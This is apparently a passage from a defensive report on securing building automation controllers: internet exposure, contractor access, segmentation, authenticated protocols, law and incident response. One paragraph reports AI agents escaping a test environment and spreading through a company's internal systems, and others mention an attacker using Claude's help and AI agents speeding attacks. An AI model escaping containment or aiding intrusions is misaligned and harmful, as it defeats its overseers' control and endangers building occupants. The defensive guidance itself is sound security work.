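Owners usually remove a controller's internet exposure by setting a router or firewall to stop passing incoming connections to it. They may also have to close an internet line that facilities staff ordered separately, or move a cellular device onto a private mobile network.

Equipment behind the firewall can still send data out. NCSC advises that every connection should start from inside the OT network. If a gateway contacts an energy-reporting service once an hour, for example, the firewall lets the service's replies through because the gateway started the exchange. It blocks connections started from outside, so internet scans no longer find the gateway.

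An attacker who takes over the reporting service may be able to send commands back along the connection, as with a contractor's cellular gateway. An owner who only wants reports should therefore set the gateway not to accept commands from the service.

Exposure can also return when a contractor replaces a router or adds a device. NCSC recommends continually scanning all of an organisation's internet addresses from outside, including unused ones. When a scan finds something, staff should check how long it has been exposed and whether it puts other equipment at risk.

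Some specialists rank this work above patching. In Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT*, the consultant Patrick Miller argues that owners of control systems cannot install updates within three days of a flaw becoming known, but can decide whether those systems are exposed to the internet. Miller's firm sells security services, but owners can take a controller off the internet without buying any. The argument is particularly strong for BACnet and Modbus controllers, because patching the device alone cannot add the identity check they lack.

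### Giving contractors one monitored way in

Contractors still need to reach the equipment they maintain. NCSC recommends sending them through an intermediary computer in a demilitarised zone (DMZ), a small separate network between the outside world and the building controls. A repair visit would then go roughly as follows:

1. The contractor requests access to a particular chiller, and building staff approve it for a few hours.
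2. The technician logs in to the intermediary with a personal account and a second proof of identity, such as a physical security key.
3. The intermediary opens its own connection to the chiller. The technician's laptop never joins the building network.
4. The intermediary records the session and ends it when the approved time runs out.

Requiring a second proof of identity prevents an intruder from logging in with a stolen password alone. CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* (2025), written with the FBI, EPA and Department of Energy, specifies a phishing-resistant kind, which gives a fake login page nothing an attacker could reuse. Personal accounts let the owner see who made a change and remove one technician's access without locking out the whole firm.

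The time limit also helps, because an account that staff open for four hours a month is closed more than 99 percent of the time. An intruder on the technician's laptop could still wait for an approved session, and waiting takes an AI agent very little effort, so limiting which equipment the account can reach matters more.

A VPN protects less if the network behind it is undivided, because a chiller technician who logs in can also reach the door locks. NCSC advises against giving each contractor a separate VPN, since one shared entry point is easier to update and monitor. That entry point concentrates risk, as a shared gateway does, so it needs prompt updates and strong logins.

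Kroll's *OT Security Lessons from the Trenches* (2025), which draws on the consultancy's assessments of building systems, reports that contractors' remote access often has no strong password policy. Kroll cites a 2021 incident in which attackers claimed to have reached the heating and ventilation system at Boston Children's Hospital through a contractor. They tried to extort the contractor, but nobody paid.

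### Separating the networks

Segmentation divides a network so that traffic passes between its parts only where a rule allows it. For most buildings, the most important boundary is between the office network and the building controls. The firewall there should block everything by default, except for a short list of allowed traffic. Office laptops, for example, do not need to send messages to an air-handling unit. The operator's workstation does, so it belongs on the building side of the boundary, and nobody should use it for email.

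Kroll also recommends separating heating and ventilation, door access, lighting and lifts from each other. An intruder who takes over a lighting controller could then send commands to other lights but not to the doors. Kroll says administrators should manage these boundaries from inside the building network. Otherwise, an intruder who stole an office administrator's password might be able to change them.

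A simple firewall filters messages by source, destination and service. NCSC regards this filtering as the minimum between parts of an OT network. But reading a pump's speed and changing it both use ordinary Modbus messages, so a simple filter that admits one will normally admit the other. A firewall that examines the contents of each message can allow the reading and block the change. It still cannot distinguish an allowed command sent by the operator from one sent by an intruder using the operator's workstation.

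If a shared gateway can command both the lighting and the doors, the two systems are no longer separate. NCSC advises keeping systems that monitor or analyse equipment from commanding it. In a building, one gateway could collect readings from all the equipment, with separate controls for the doors.

### One-way links for readings

Systems that produce energy reports, tenants' bills and fault statistics need data from the building but never need to send anything back. An owner can connect them through a data diode, a device whose hardware passes data in only one direction. A firewall rule can have a similar effect, but somebody may later change it by mistake, which cannot happen with a diode because its direction is not a setting.

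BACnet and Modbus readings normally involve a request and a reply, and a one-way diode cannot carry both. A computer inside the building network therefore requests the readings and sends copies through the diode to a database in the DMZ. Office software queries the copy and has no path to the original. NCSC recommends this arrangement for sharing stored OT data. It advises against installing two diodes in opposite directions to restore two-way traffic, because software inside the protected network would then have to process data from outside.

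A diode can't be used for remote repairs, and a small office may find it hard to justify. NCSC suggests such hardware controls for organisations facing a high threat or high risk, which could include a hospital or a large data centre.

### Hardening the gateway

A gateway that remains in use needs protection of its own. NCSC calls such devices high-value targets because each serves many others.

Installers can start by turning off functions that nobody uses. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA advise owners of the Siemens controllers to disable web pages and communication protocols they do not need, and the same reasoning applies to gateways. A gateway that serves only BACnet and Modbus equipment does not need its LonTalk functions, and disabling them can keep attackers from exploiting any weaknesses in them.

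Changing default passwords takes little effort, and some evidence supports it. In Monterrey, a password that was neither a default nor easy to guess stopped an attacker who had Claude's help. Kroll often finds building equipment that still has its default login, though it gives no figures. CISA warns that an installer or maintenance firm can introduce weak settings during normal work, so the owner should check the settings again after each visit.

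Patching takes more planning. WBDG warns that automated patching can stop building controls from working, so staff have to test and schedule updates themselves. Devices at the network boundary are easier to keep current, and NCSC recommends modern firewalls there that owners can update or replace without stopping the controls behind them. It also says that a product whose manufacturer no longer issues security updates should not act as a security barrier. This rules out many older gateways, even carefully configured ones.

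### An office building before and after

These measures work best together. In a hypothetical office building, one gateway connects an air-handling unit, a chiller, lighting, door access and electricity meters. The gateway's web page is on the internet so the manager can check the building from home. The office and building networks are joined. The firm that maintains the air-handling unit and chiller has a permanent VPN account and has also fitted the chiller with its own cellular device.

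The owner makes five changes:

- The inventory reveals the cellular device, and the contractor removes it.
- The gateway's web page comes off the internet.
- A firewall separates the office from the building controls, and the building systems from each other.
- The contractor's account now works only through the monitored entry point, for approved jobs on the air-handling unit and chiller.
- A one-way link sends meter readings to a database that office staff can use.

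| System | From the internet | From the office network | From the contractor's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Before: yes. After: no | Before: yes. After: no | Before: yes. After: no |
| Air-handling unit | Before: yes. After: no | Before: yes. After: no | Before: yes. After: during approved jobs |
| Chiller | Before: yes. After: no | Before: yes. After: no | Before: yes. After: during approved jobs |
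| Lighting | Before: yes. After: no | Before: yes. After: no | Before: yes. After: no |
| Door access | Before: yes. After: no | Before: yes. After: no | Before: yes. After: no |
| Electricity meters | Before: yes. After: no | Before: yes. After: no, but staff see a copy of the readings | Before: yes. After: no |

Before the work, an attacker had some path in all 18 combinations of system and starting point. An attacker now has a path in only two of them, for a few hours at a time.

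The figure of two out of 18 understates the remaining risk. The air-handling unit still exchanges data with the gateway, so an intruder who took it over during an approved job might be able to attack the gateway next and reach the lights and doors from there. The result also depends on every rule being correct, and even AISI's Zero Energy range had a misconfigured router. The controllers also still accept commands from any sender, so someone who plugs a laptop into the right cable in a plant room can control them.

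### How the official guidance compares

Three of the main guidance documents list their measures, and the table shows each measure's position in those lists. CISA did not number its 2025 list, so its column gives each measure's place from the top.

| Measure | CISA, May 2025 | NCSC, January 2026 | NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Part of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Removing internet exposure | 1 | 2 | 3 |
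| Changing default passwords | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Controlling remote access | 3 | 2 and 3 | 4 |
| Segmentation | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Patching | Not listed | 5 | 2 |
| Ability to operate by hand | 5 | 1 | Not listed |

The differences mostly reflect each document's purpose. The five agencies, which put patching second, were responding to attackers developing ways to exploit known flaws in particular Siemens controllers. They refer owners of any PLC to the 2025 list, which puts exposure first. NCSC follows the order in which an engineer might design a connection. It begins with a written business case that states why the connection is needed, what harm a compromise could do and which senior person accepts the risk. It describes its principles as goals, not minimum requirements.

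Only one of the four is aimed specifically at building automation, an infographic that NIST published on 19 August 2026. It lists immediate steps for owners with limited resources, and NIST developed it with people who work on building controls. NIST also recommends it to water, transport, health and food organisations. An earlier, similar NIST sheet covers control systems in general. Its fifth to seventh steps are restricting which programs may run, preparing to recover from an incident, and monitoring traffic at the system's boundaries.

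For a typical building, it makes the most sense to take an inventory first and then follow the 2025 order. An owner can often remove internet exposure and change passwords within days, and both steps help protect equipment that no patch can fix.

These three documents broadly agree, but they are closer to one expert opinion than to three independent ones, because CISA and the FBI contributed to all three lists and the August advisory refers readers to the other two.

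NIST is revising its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (SP 800-82). The current final version, Revision 3, was published in September 2023. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) invited suggestions between 22 January and 23 February 2026. NIST then released a draft of Revision 4 on 21 September and accepted comments until 30 November. According to NIST, the draft adds introductory material on building automation and expands the advice on managing equipment records and monitoring networks. It also applies "zero trust" principles, under which a device isn't trusted just because it is on the internal network.

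More specific advice for buildings will take longer. NIST's *Cybersecurity for Building Systems* describes a multi-year project to work out which protections different types of building need at different levels of security. An office and a hospital could then follow different lists of protections.

### Evidence that removing paths works

The case for removing internet exposure rests mainly on logic, since a stranger on the internet cannot send a command directly to a controller that has no path to the internet. It is uncertain whether warnings persuade owners to act and how much the other measures reduce successful attacks.

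The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a volunteer group that warns owners about insecure systems, ran one of the larger campaigns on building controls. According to *Exposed BACnet Devices* (Janssen, 2023), DIVD researchers came across exposed BACnet equipment in December 2021 while looking for a different flaw. A search of Shodan's records listed 29,736 systems. DIVD's own scan found 12,572, about 42 percent as many, and the group notified their owners.

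DIVD's case file, *Exposed BACnet devices*, lists two rounds of notices, on 8 February and 20 April 2022. DIVD advised owners to let only their building management systems reach the controllers and to give contractors a VPN. It also told them to block connections from the controllers to office machines, so that an intruder could not use a controller to get into the rest of the network. DIVD closed the case on the day of the second round. The campaign shows that volunteers can find and warn thousands of owners, but neither account gives a later count that would show how many acted.

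Years of official warnings have not clearly reduced the number of control systems exposed to the internet, though the number might have grown faster without them. Yaben and colleagues found 7,251 exposed BACnet servers in December 2023, 42 percent fewer than DIVD had found almost two years earlier. But the two teams used different scanning methods, and devices also go offline because owners replace them or change internet provider. Censys, which has repeated its own survey, found 4 percent more exposed control systems of all kinds in early 2026 than in 2024.

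A future campaign could measure its effect by warning a randomly chosen half of the owners and scanning again before warning the rest. With 12,572 systems, each half would contain 6,286. If 20 percent of the warned group and 15 percent of the unwarned group no longer appeared in the second scan, the difference would be about 314 systems, far more than chance would normally produce.

The case for segmentation, monitored remote access and one-way links rests mostly on expert judgement and reasoning about how networks work. Insurers could compare claims from buildings with and without these defences, but none is known to have published such a comparison for building controls. Individual cases support parts of the argument. Lappeenranta's heating controls, for instance, went back into service behind a firewall, but one recovery cannot show how much a firewall reduces risk in general.

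### Cost, leases and contractors

Small owners may not be able to afford all these measures, but the costs vary widely. Closing a path through a router or changing a password mostly takes staff time, while dividing an old network may require new equipment and a period without some controls. For organisations that cannot do everything at once, NCSC suggests ranking systems by their importance, whether they have fail-safes or spares, how long the change would take and whether attackers are active. It adds that the cheapest option may not be the most effective.

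As a simple test, a measure that costs S per year is worth buying if it reduces the yearly chance of a serious outage by more than S/L, where L is the loss from the outage. In an invented example, a firewall and a remote-access service cost $6,000 a year. To pay for themselves, they must reduce the chance by at least 3 percentage points in an office that would lose $200,000, but by only 0.12 points in a data centre that would lose $5 million. The same equipment can therefore be sensible in one building and hard to justify in another. In the office, the free measures should come first.

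Split ownership is harder to solve with money. In a rented building, the landlord may own the controls and choose the contractor while the tenant suffers the outage. The tenant can separate its office network from the landlord's, which protects its computers but not the cooling. For the security of the controls, the tenant depends on the lease. A new lease could require the landlord to keep an inventory, remove exposed devices and tell tenants who has remote access. Following NCSC's advice to name one senior person who accepts the risk of each connection would also help, since landlord and tenant can otherwise each assume the other has checked it. Tenants with existing leases may have little leverage until renewal.

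Contractors also reasonably object that the new controls will prolong an outage if the heating fails at night and nobody is available to approve a session. NCSC allows for emergency accounts that bypass the usual checks, provided that any use triggers an urgent alarm. It also advises owners to check whether their contracts let them replace remote support with a site visit if they have to close the connection.

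Monitored remote access also has to be quick enough that people use it. Reeve and colleagues found that contractors installed cellular gateways partly to avoid customers' slow security procedures. If an owner takes a week to approve a login, a contractor may soon install another unrecorded device.

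## Authenticated protocols and the replacement of old equipment

Even behind firewalls and monitored logins, a controller still carries out commands from any sender whose messages get through. Newer versions of BACnet, KNX and Modbus address this weakness by requiring devices to authenticate themselves. These versions are effective against unknown senders but much less so against an intruder who has taken over a trusted device, and most old equipment cannot use them.

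### How BACnet Secure Connect admits a device

BACnet Secure Connect (BACnet/SC), which ASHRAE approved in November 2019, uses certificates to admit devices to a network. A certificate is a file that contains a device's public key and the signature of the certificate authority, the service that issued it. The device keeps a matching private key secret. Other devices can use the public key to check that the device holds the private key without learning the private key itself.

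A new air-handling controller joins the network as follows:

1. The controller generates its two keys and sends the public one to the building's certificate authority.
2. The authority signs a certificate for the controller. The installer loads it, together with the authority's own certificate, which every device on the network has.
3. The controller opens an encrypted connection to a hub, a central device that passes messages between all the others.
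4. The controller and the hub each check that the other's certificate carries the right signature and that the other holds the matching private key.
5. If either check fails, the connection ends. If both succeed, the controller can exchange BACnet messages with the rest of the network.

BACnet/SC uses the same kind of encryption as websites, but both sides of a connection check each other's certificates, whereas a web browser normally checks only the website's. *How Digital Certificates are Used in BACnet/SC* (2026) adds that the building has its own certificate authority instead of relying on the public ones that issue certificates to websites. An intruder who plugs a laptop into an ordinary BACnet network can change a set point, but the hub on a BACnet/SC network would refuse the laptop because the building's authority never signed a certificate for it.

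The hub is a single point of failure. In *BACnet Secure Connect*, Fisher, Isler and Osborne (2019) explain that every device must therefore be able to switch to a backup hub, although some of the layouts they describe treat the backup as optional. The hub also decrypts each message before passing it on, so an intruder who controlled the hub could read, alter or forge messages. Two devices can avoid this risk by connecting directly, if both support it.

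### What a trusted device can still do

BACnet/SC controls which devices can join the network but not what they do after joining. In an addendum to the standard, ASHRAE (2024) acknowledged that the devices on such a network "all have equal authority". A thermostat with a valid certificate can send any command that the operator's workstation can. The first premise therefore no longer holds for outsiders, though it still holds for anyone who has taken over a device on the network. A gateway is the most useful device to take over, because it has a valid certificate and routinely sends commands to other equipment.

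The addendum lets devices require permission for a command or a configuration change, while most readings stay open to every device. The controller that receives the command can keep its own list of who may do what, or the sender can present a digital pass signed by a central server. The pass works only for the device it was issued to, so a thief cannot use a stolen one.

ASHRAE gives the example of a compromised air-volume box, the device that regulates how much air enters a room. The box could still send false readings to its air-handling unit, but it could no longer pose as the workstation and send commands to other equipment. Permissions do less to contain a compromised gateway, because a gateway that controls the heating, lighting and doors needs permissions for all of them.

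Few installed products are likely to support permissions yet. They were added in revision 29 of the protocol in November 2024, according to ASHRAE SSPC 135's *Addendum 135-2020cp Now Published* (2024), an announcement from the committee that maintains BACnet. In December 2025 BACnet Testing Laboratories, which certifies BACnet products, still accepted products at revision 18, so a newly certified controller can lack permissions. Products that have them may also be hard to use together, since ASHRAE's *Managed BACnet Guidance, Volume 1* (2025), a guide for manufacturers, lists a common way to configure permissions as still to be defined.

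### Old devices behind a translating router

BACnet/SC can work alongside older equipment. A router with a certificate passes messages between the secure network and the old one. *What BACnet Secure Connect Is*, a guide from the software supplier Chipkin, describes this as the normal way for a site to adopt the protocol.

Adding a secure router leaves the old network unchanged. Fisher and colleagues note that the router protects a field-bus cable from attackers on the office network or the internet, but not from someone who can touch the cable. That person might also be able to reach the secure side. ASHRAE's guide describes a building with a BACnet/SC backbone and an ordinary BACnet network on one floor. Without filtering at the router, anyone with physical access to that floor's network would have full access to every BACnet network in the building.

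ASHRAE's remedy is a router that filters by direction. The workstation on the backbone can send any command to the floor, while devices on the floor can only read values from the backbone. This works because room controllers rarely need to send commands to central equipment. The router also makes up for a limit on firewalls. Encryption prevents a firewall between two BACnet/SC devices from detecting whether a message reads a value or changes it, so the filtering has to happen where the encrypted connection ends.

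### Certificates that expire

Certificates also create new work for building staff. Each one has an expiry date, after which the device cannot connect. An air-handling unit with an expired certificate would probably keep running on its own controller, but operators could no longer monitor it or change its schedule. Reconnecting it may require the manufacturer's own tools.

IT departments in high-security organisations are likely to insist on certificate lifetimes of a year or less, according to *How Digital Certificates are Used in BACnet/SC*. In a hypothetical building with 300 devices, yearly renewal at ten minutes per device would take 50 hours a year. Five-year certificates would cut that to an average of ten hours a year, but a stolen certificate could stay useful for five times as long. If one yearly renewal in 200 went wrong, devices would drop off the network 22 or 23 times over 15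 years.

Software can do much of this work. Since January 2022 the standard has included a common method for replacing certificates over the network, but manufacturers' own tools are still used more often. Each tool generally works only with its manufacturer's devices, so a building with controllers from five companies may need five procedures.

Cancelling a certificate before it expires is even harder, because building products seldom support the online lists of cancelled certificates that websites can use. The recommended approach is to replace the authority's certificate and issue a new certificate to every remaining device. In the hypothetical building, the theft of one controller would require 299 new certificates, which would take another 50 hours of manual work.

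Guidance conflicts on whether the expiry of the certificate authority's own certificate affects devices. *How Digital Certificates are Used in BACnet/SC* states that it does not, but ASHRAE warns that a device may be unable to connect if its clock is outside that certificate's lifetime. Products may differ, so it is safer to renew the certificate before it expires. The warning also means that a wrong clock can prevent a device from connecting even when all its certificates are valid.

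### KNX Secure and Modbus/TCP Security

KNX Secure combines KNX IP Secure, which encrypts traffic on IP networks, with KNX Data Secure, which protects messages between devices over any cable or radio link. The installer loads the building's keys onto each device using that device's unique code. Devices in a protected group then accept a message only if its sender has the group's key. This closes the gap in the original protocol, whose passwords protected configuration but not everyday commands.

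Every device in a protected group has to support KNX Data Secure. If one wall switch is too old to support it, the owner must replace the switch or leave that group of lamps unprotected. The devices in a group also share a key, so an intruder who extracted it from one lamp controller could command the others.

Modbus/TCP Security, which the Modbus Organization published in 2018, puts ordinary Modbus messages inside an encrypted connection and requires certificates from both sides. A certificate can also state a role, such as operator or technician. A pump could then let operators and technicians read its speed but let only technicians change its limits. The manufacturer decides what each role may do, so the same role can have different permissions on pumps from different manufacturers. The standard covers only the network variant of Modbus, which excludes the many meters and pumps that use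 serial cables.

Little independent evidence exists on how well any of these protocols withstand attack. In their 2024 survey, Morales-Gonzalez and colleagues found little research on the secure extensions of building protocols. The NDSS study described earlier found a flaw that crashed management software in a system using BACnet/SC, so authentication does not remove implementation flaws.

### What LonWorks owners can do

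The Neuron chip line ended in 2025, which will probably make replacement LonWorks equipment harder to find, but existing equipment still works. Claroty reports that EnOcean still supplies LonTalk software and interface hardware, and that the trade body LonMark maintains the standards and certifies devices. An owner can therefore keep a working installation running for some years.

The most practical course is usually to keep the LonWorks devices on their own cable behind a gateway and, as they fail, replace them with devices that use another protocol. EnOcean's SmartServer, which connects LonWorks to newer systems, received BACnet certification in 2025 (Instsignpost, 2025). The certification shows that the gateway works with other BACnet products, but not that it is secure, and the gateway adds no identity check to the LonWorks devices behind it. Owners can turn on LonTalk's optional authentication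 where the devices support it, though its short shared key gives only weak protection.

### Compatibility and adoption

Manufacturers took years to show that their BACnet/SC products could work together. Automation Magazine's *BACnet/SC products interconnected for the first time* (2022) describes a test event in Switzerland in May 2022, two and a half years after the protocol was approved. About 50 participants from 23 suppliers attended, and the results were confidential. According to *Learn How BACnet Secure Connect Is Changing System Integration* (2025), Cimetrics, which sells BACnet/SC equipment, was still working with the US Army Corps of Engineers in late 2025 to validate that different manufacturers' products are compatible for federal projects.

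The Swiss test installation in Lucerne, which has 27 BACnet devices at six simulated sites, could provide independent evidence. Its designers wanted to study whether security features from different manufacturers are compatible, but Marek and colleagues report no results on this. Only one site uses BACnet/SC, and all three controllers listed there come from Siemens, so connecting them would be an easy test of compatibility. The routers that link the sites come from another manufacturer.

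The hackathon at the installation shows more about the problems that encryption does not solve. Participants found six kinds of weakness, including fixed passwords and secret keys built into products, and web pages that could let an attacker run commands. Marek and colleagues do not say which sites were affected. An intruder who can log in to a controller's web page with a built-in password does not need to send it a BACnet message, so BACnet/SC would not prevent the attack.

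No public count of BACnet/SC installations seems to exist. BACnet International's *Journal of Building Automation* (2025) cites an estimate that over 75 percent of automation projects for new commercial buildings specify BACnet, and BACnet International counts more than 1,600 certified products. Both figures cover all types of BACnet, not just BACnet/SC. Albireo Energy (2026), a firm that installs building controls, reports that several manufacturers now support BACnet/SC "in various forms", but cautions that supporting the protocol is not the same as having independently tested security.

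Equipment lifetimes put a rough upper limit on BACnet/SC adoption. ASHRAE gives building devices an installed life of 10 to 20 years, and products from different manufacturers first connected over BACnet/SC about four and a half years ago. If owners replace devices only when they wear out, they have replaced between 23 and 45 percent of them since then. Even if every replacement had used BACnet/SC, which is very unlikely, more than half of all devices would still lack it.

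### Why replacement is slow

Owners have little reason to replace a controller that still regulates the temperature. Replacement also costs more than the device itself. Many controllers are above ceilings or on roofs, and a technician has to reach each one, copy its settings and test the equipment afterwards. BACnet/SC, the secure version of BACnet, needs an Internet Protocol (IP) network, so a controller on a slow field bus may need new cabling as well. BACnet's developers designed BACnet/SC to connect to old networks through routers so that owners would not have to replace everything.

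Many devices outlast their manufacturer's support. Claroty's notices about flaws in three Trane building products list a software update for only one. Owners of the other two may have to isolate or replace them. The lack of updates matters most when the product is a gateway that other equipment relies on for protection.

It is often unclear who is responsible for the new work. Marek and colleagues observe that secure protocols need IT support throughout their life for certificates, updates and settings, yet IT staff rarely help set up a building's controls. ASHRAE wants the owner to keep control of the certificate authority, because otherwise each change of contractor could force the owner to reissue every certificate.

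### What the law requires of manufacturers and operators

ASHRAE's standards are voluntary unless a government makes them compulsory, and the main laws on connected products and essential services do not require a particular building protocol. These laws set general duties, most of which apply to new products or to particular kinds of organisation.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act places the broadest duties on manufacturers. It covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a problem and a fuller report within 72 hours. This reporting duty also covers products they sold before then.

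Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the remaining duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess the risks of each product, sell it with secure default settings, protect it from unauthorised access and fix vulnerabilities during a stated support period. The support period must reflect how long people are likely to use the product, and must be at least five years unless the product's expected life is shorter. A manufacturer that offered only five years of support for a controller that lasts 15 years would have to justify it.

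Products that reach the market before that date are exempt from these later requirements unless someone substantially modifies them. Identical spare parts are also exempt. A controller installed in November 2027 could therefore stay in use until 2047 without ever having to meet the requirements.

The NIS2 Directive applies to operators and requires medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors to manage the risks to their networks, including risks from suppliers. They must also send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. The sectors include hospitals, data centres and district heating, but not property management, so an ordinary office landlord usually has no duty under NIS2. A large energy supplier that rents the office does have duties, and can press the landlord for better security through the lease. Details vary between EU countries because each puts the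 directive into its own national law.

British and American rules cover less of a typical building:

| Rule | Who has duties | What falls outside |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers, importers and distributors of connected products | Most duties for products already on the market before 11 December 2027 |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Medium and large organisations in listed sectors | Most office landlords and small organisations |
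| UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 | Manufacturers, importers and sellers of consumer devices | Controls made only for business customers |
| California's connected-device law | Manufacturers of devices sold in the state | Equipment sold before 2020 |
| US IoT Cybersecurity Improvement Act of 2020 | Federal agencies, when they buy connected devices | Private buildings |

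The British and Californian laws both target weak default passwords, which would help protect a gateway's login page, but neither requires a controller to check who sent a BACnet command. In November 2025 the British government introduced a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which proposed to extend existing rules for essential services to data centres and to firms that manage other organisations' IT.

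These laws will probably improve new equipment, but the owner of an existing office building will still have to decide what to do about the devices already installed.

### Converting everything or protecting the gateway

A building owner could replace every controller with one that uses an authenticated protocol, or leave the old controllers in place and protect only the gateway and its outside links.

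Protecting the gateway is far cheaper than full conversion and protects against attackers who come from the internet or the office network. It fails if an intruder takes over the gateway or bypasses it, and it doesn't stop someone who reaches the cable in a hotel corridor. Full conversion stops that person and makes it harder to move from one compromised device to the next. But without permissions, a compromised gateway can do as much harm in a converted building as in an unconverted one.

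Whether to convert old controllers depends on the size of the possible loss. In a hypothetical building with 300 controllers, the owner has already protected the gateway, and converting the controllers would lower the yearly chance of a serious attack by one more percentage point for 15 years. If a serious attack would cost L, the conversion is worth 15 × 0.01 × L, or 0.15L.

Suppose replacing the controllers early costs $450,000, and renewing certificates takes 50 hours a year at $80 an hour, or $60,000 over the period. The total is $510,000, so conversion pays only if L is above $3.4 million. Some data centres and hospitals might reach that figure, but few offices would.

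The result changes if the owner has to replace worn-out controllers anyway. If secure models cost $100 more each, the extra expense is $30,000 plus the certificate work, and L only has to exceed $600,000. With five-year certificates, the work costs $12,000 instead of $60,000, and the threshold falls to $280,000. In this case, the certificate policy affects the decision more than the hardware price does.

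For most existing buildings, it is therefore better to protect the gateway now and choose authenticated equipment whenever a controller needs replacing. The owner can specify in the purchase contract BACnet/SC with permissions, a common method of renewing certificates, and security updates for the device's expected life. Otherwise, the new equipment may accept commands from any sender for another 15 years.

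The case for using authenticated protocols throughout is stronger in new buildings, because the owner has to buy controllers and cabling anyway. It is also stronger in hospitals and data centres where many people can reach the wiring or where a short outage is dangerous. Even in these buildings, field-bus sensors and serial meters may have to stay on separate networks behind a filtering router.

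## Stopping an attack in progress and limiting the damage

Some attackers will get past the firewall and the monitored login. Whether they then cause harm depends on how quickly staff or automatic controls respond, and on what the equipment does if neither responds. AI agents can leave less time to respond.

### How much time staff have

*Reimagining Cyber for a Faster Fight* (Medairy and Turner, 2026) describes a Booz Allen simulation in which an automated attacker took full control of the network in six minutes. A conventional security team needed 45 minutes to get from an alert to the incident commander's approval of a response. Even if the alert came the moment the attack began, the approval came 39 minutes after the attacker had full control, and the team still had to carry out the response.

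The simulation measured control of an office network, not of building equipment, and six minutes is unusually fast. Medairy and Turner also cite the security company ReliaQuest, which found that intruders took 34 minutes on average to move from one computer to others, and four minutes in the fastest case. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours for AISI's Zero Energy range. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a design for an automated defence system, describes a real breach in 2026 in which AI agents that had escaped from a test environment spread through the internal systems of the AI company Hugging Face over a weekend. That is far slower than six minutes, but many buildings have nobody watching the network at weekends.

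A building's thermal margin gives staff some extra time. Suppose the alert sounds as the attack begins, the attacker takes a time A to reach the controls, and the space then takes a time t to become too hot or too cold. Staff prevent the harm if they restore the service within a time R, where

R < A + t.

If A is six minutes and the server room in the earlier example overheats 20 minutes after it loses cooling, staff have 26 minutes, so a 45-minute response is too late. The apartment building takes about ten hours to cool to 16 °C when it is −20 °C outside, so the same response is easily fast enough. The formula does not help with door locks, because they respond to a command at once.

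### Controls that act without a person

A firewall that blocks everything except a short list of allowed traffic works however fast an attack moves, because staff decided what to allow months earlier. The same is true of a gateway that the installer has set to read the electricity meters but never write to them.

Automatic isolation is the next fastest control. When an alarm sounds, software cuts the gateway's links to the office network and the internet. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, timed a similar response on a mock records service in the cloud. After an intruder logged in to a decoy, the system refused their next request for data within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login. An earlier version took 266 milliseconds. A legitimate user of the same service completed all 100 requests. These are single measurements on a small test system, but they suggest that most of the 45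 minutes in Booz Allen's simulation was spent on human decisions rather than technical delays.

Medairy and Turner therefore recommend making the decisions in advance and sorting them by risk. Low-risk responses run automatically, medium-risk ones need one person's confirmation, and people take high-risk decisions from a prepared script. A building owner could apply the idea like this:

| Response | Who decides | Cost of a false alarm |
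|---|---|---|
| Cut the gateway's links to the internet and office network | Software | Energy reports and remote support stop for a while |
| Suspend a contractor's account | One person on call | A repair waits |
| Stop the gateway sending commands to heating and ventilation | Building engineer, from a written plan | Staff adjust settings by hand |
| Disconnect smoke control | Fire-safety staff only | People could be hurt in a fire |

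Isolation does not undo changes the attacker has already made. If the attacker changed an air-handling unit's set point to 10 °C before the link was cut, the controller will keep aiming for 10 °C. The plan has to include restoring safe settings, either from a copy in the controller or by hand at the unit.

### Alarms on unusual commands

Network traffic in building automation systems is repetitive, which helps software detect changes. In *Enhancing Attack Detection Capabilities in BACnet/IP Networks Using Machine-Learning Models*, Manzella and Hastings simulated a small heating and cooling network with a central controller, an air-handling unit, a chiller and two zones. They trained five detectors on normal traffic only and tested them on six kinds of attack.

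The best detector overall caught more than 99 percent of the messages in attacks that flooded the network or searched it for devices, with few false alarms. It caught 93 percent of tampering messages, such as an extreme temperature setting or a command to turn off a fan, but about a third of the messages it flagged as tampering were harmless. Another detector had about half that share of false alarms but missed almost all of the floods, so an owner might need both.

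False alarms would probably be a bigger problem in a real building, because the test data contained many attack messages and a real network may carry none for years. If a building sends 100,000 messages a day and the detector wrongly flags one in 1,000, staff would get 100 false alarms a day and would soon stop reading them.

Simple rules can reduce the number of false alarms. The simulated controller sent many of its commands at fixed times, when it started the equipment in the morning and shut it down in the evening. In a building with a similar routine, an alarm on any set-point change at 3 a.m. should rarely be false. An alarm on commands from unfamiliar machines could be even more useful, since perhaps only two or three machines normally change settings. Manzella and Hastings hid the senders' addresses from their detectors because one simulated machine sent all the attacks, and its address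 would have made the test too easy. They expect detectors that use addresses to perform better on real networks.

Neither rule would flag an intruder who used the operator's own workstation during the day. An alarm on the value being set can catch some of these intrusions, for example by warning staff whenever someone sets a cold room above 0 °C.

All these alarms depend on records that many controllers do not keep. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with four other US departments and agencies, warns that logging in OT is often minimal. Owners may therefore have to record commands at the gateway or from the network.

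### Why automatic blocking can be dangerous

In some buildings, the ventilation fans also remove smoke or keep it out of the stairwells. During a fire, many fans and dampers change state at once, perhaps at night. A detector trained on ordinary days could misclassify this as an attack, and blocking the commands could let smoke spread. Smoke control therefore needs to work without the gateway, and automatic blocking should not be able to affect it.

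Heating fails more slowly, but the same trade-off applies. Let q be the share of alarms that are real, B the harm that blocking prevents when an alarm is real, and H the harm it causes when the alarm is false. Automatic blocking is worthwhile only if

qB > (1 − q)H.

If one alarm in 100 is real, blocking is worthwhile only when the damage it prevents in a real attack is more than 99 times the harm it causes in a false alarm. Cutting an office gateway's internet link might cost $100 in lost reports and delayed support, so it would have to prevent more than $9,900 of damage in a real attack. Stopping the fans in a hospital isolation room could injure someone, and very few alarms are reliable enough to justify that risk.

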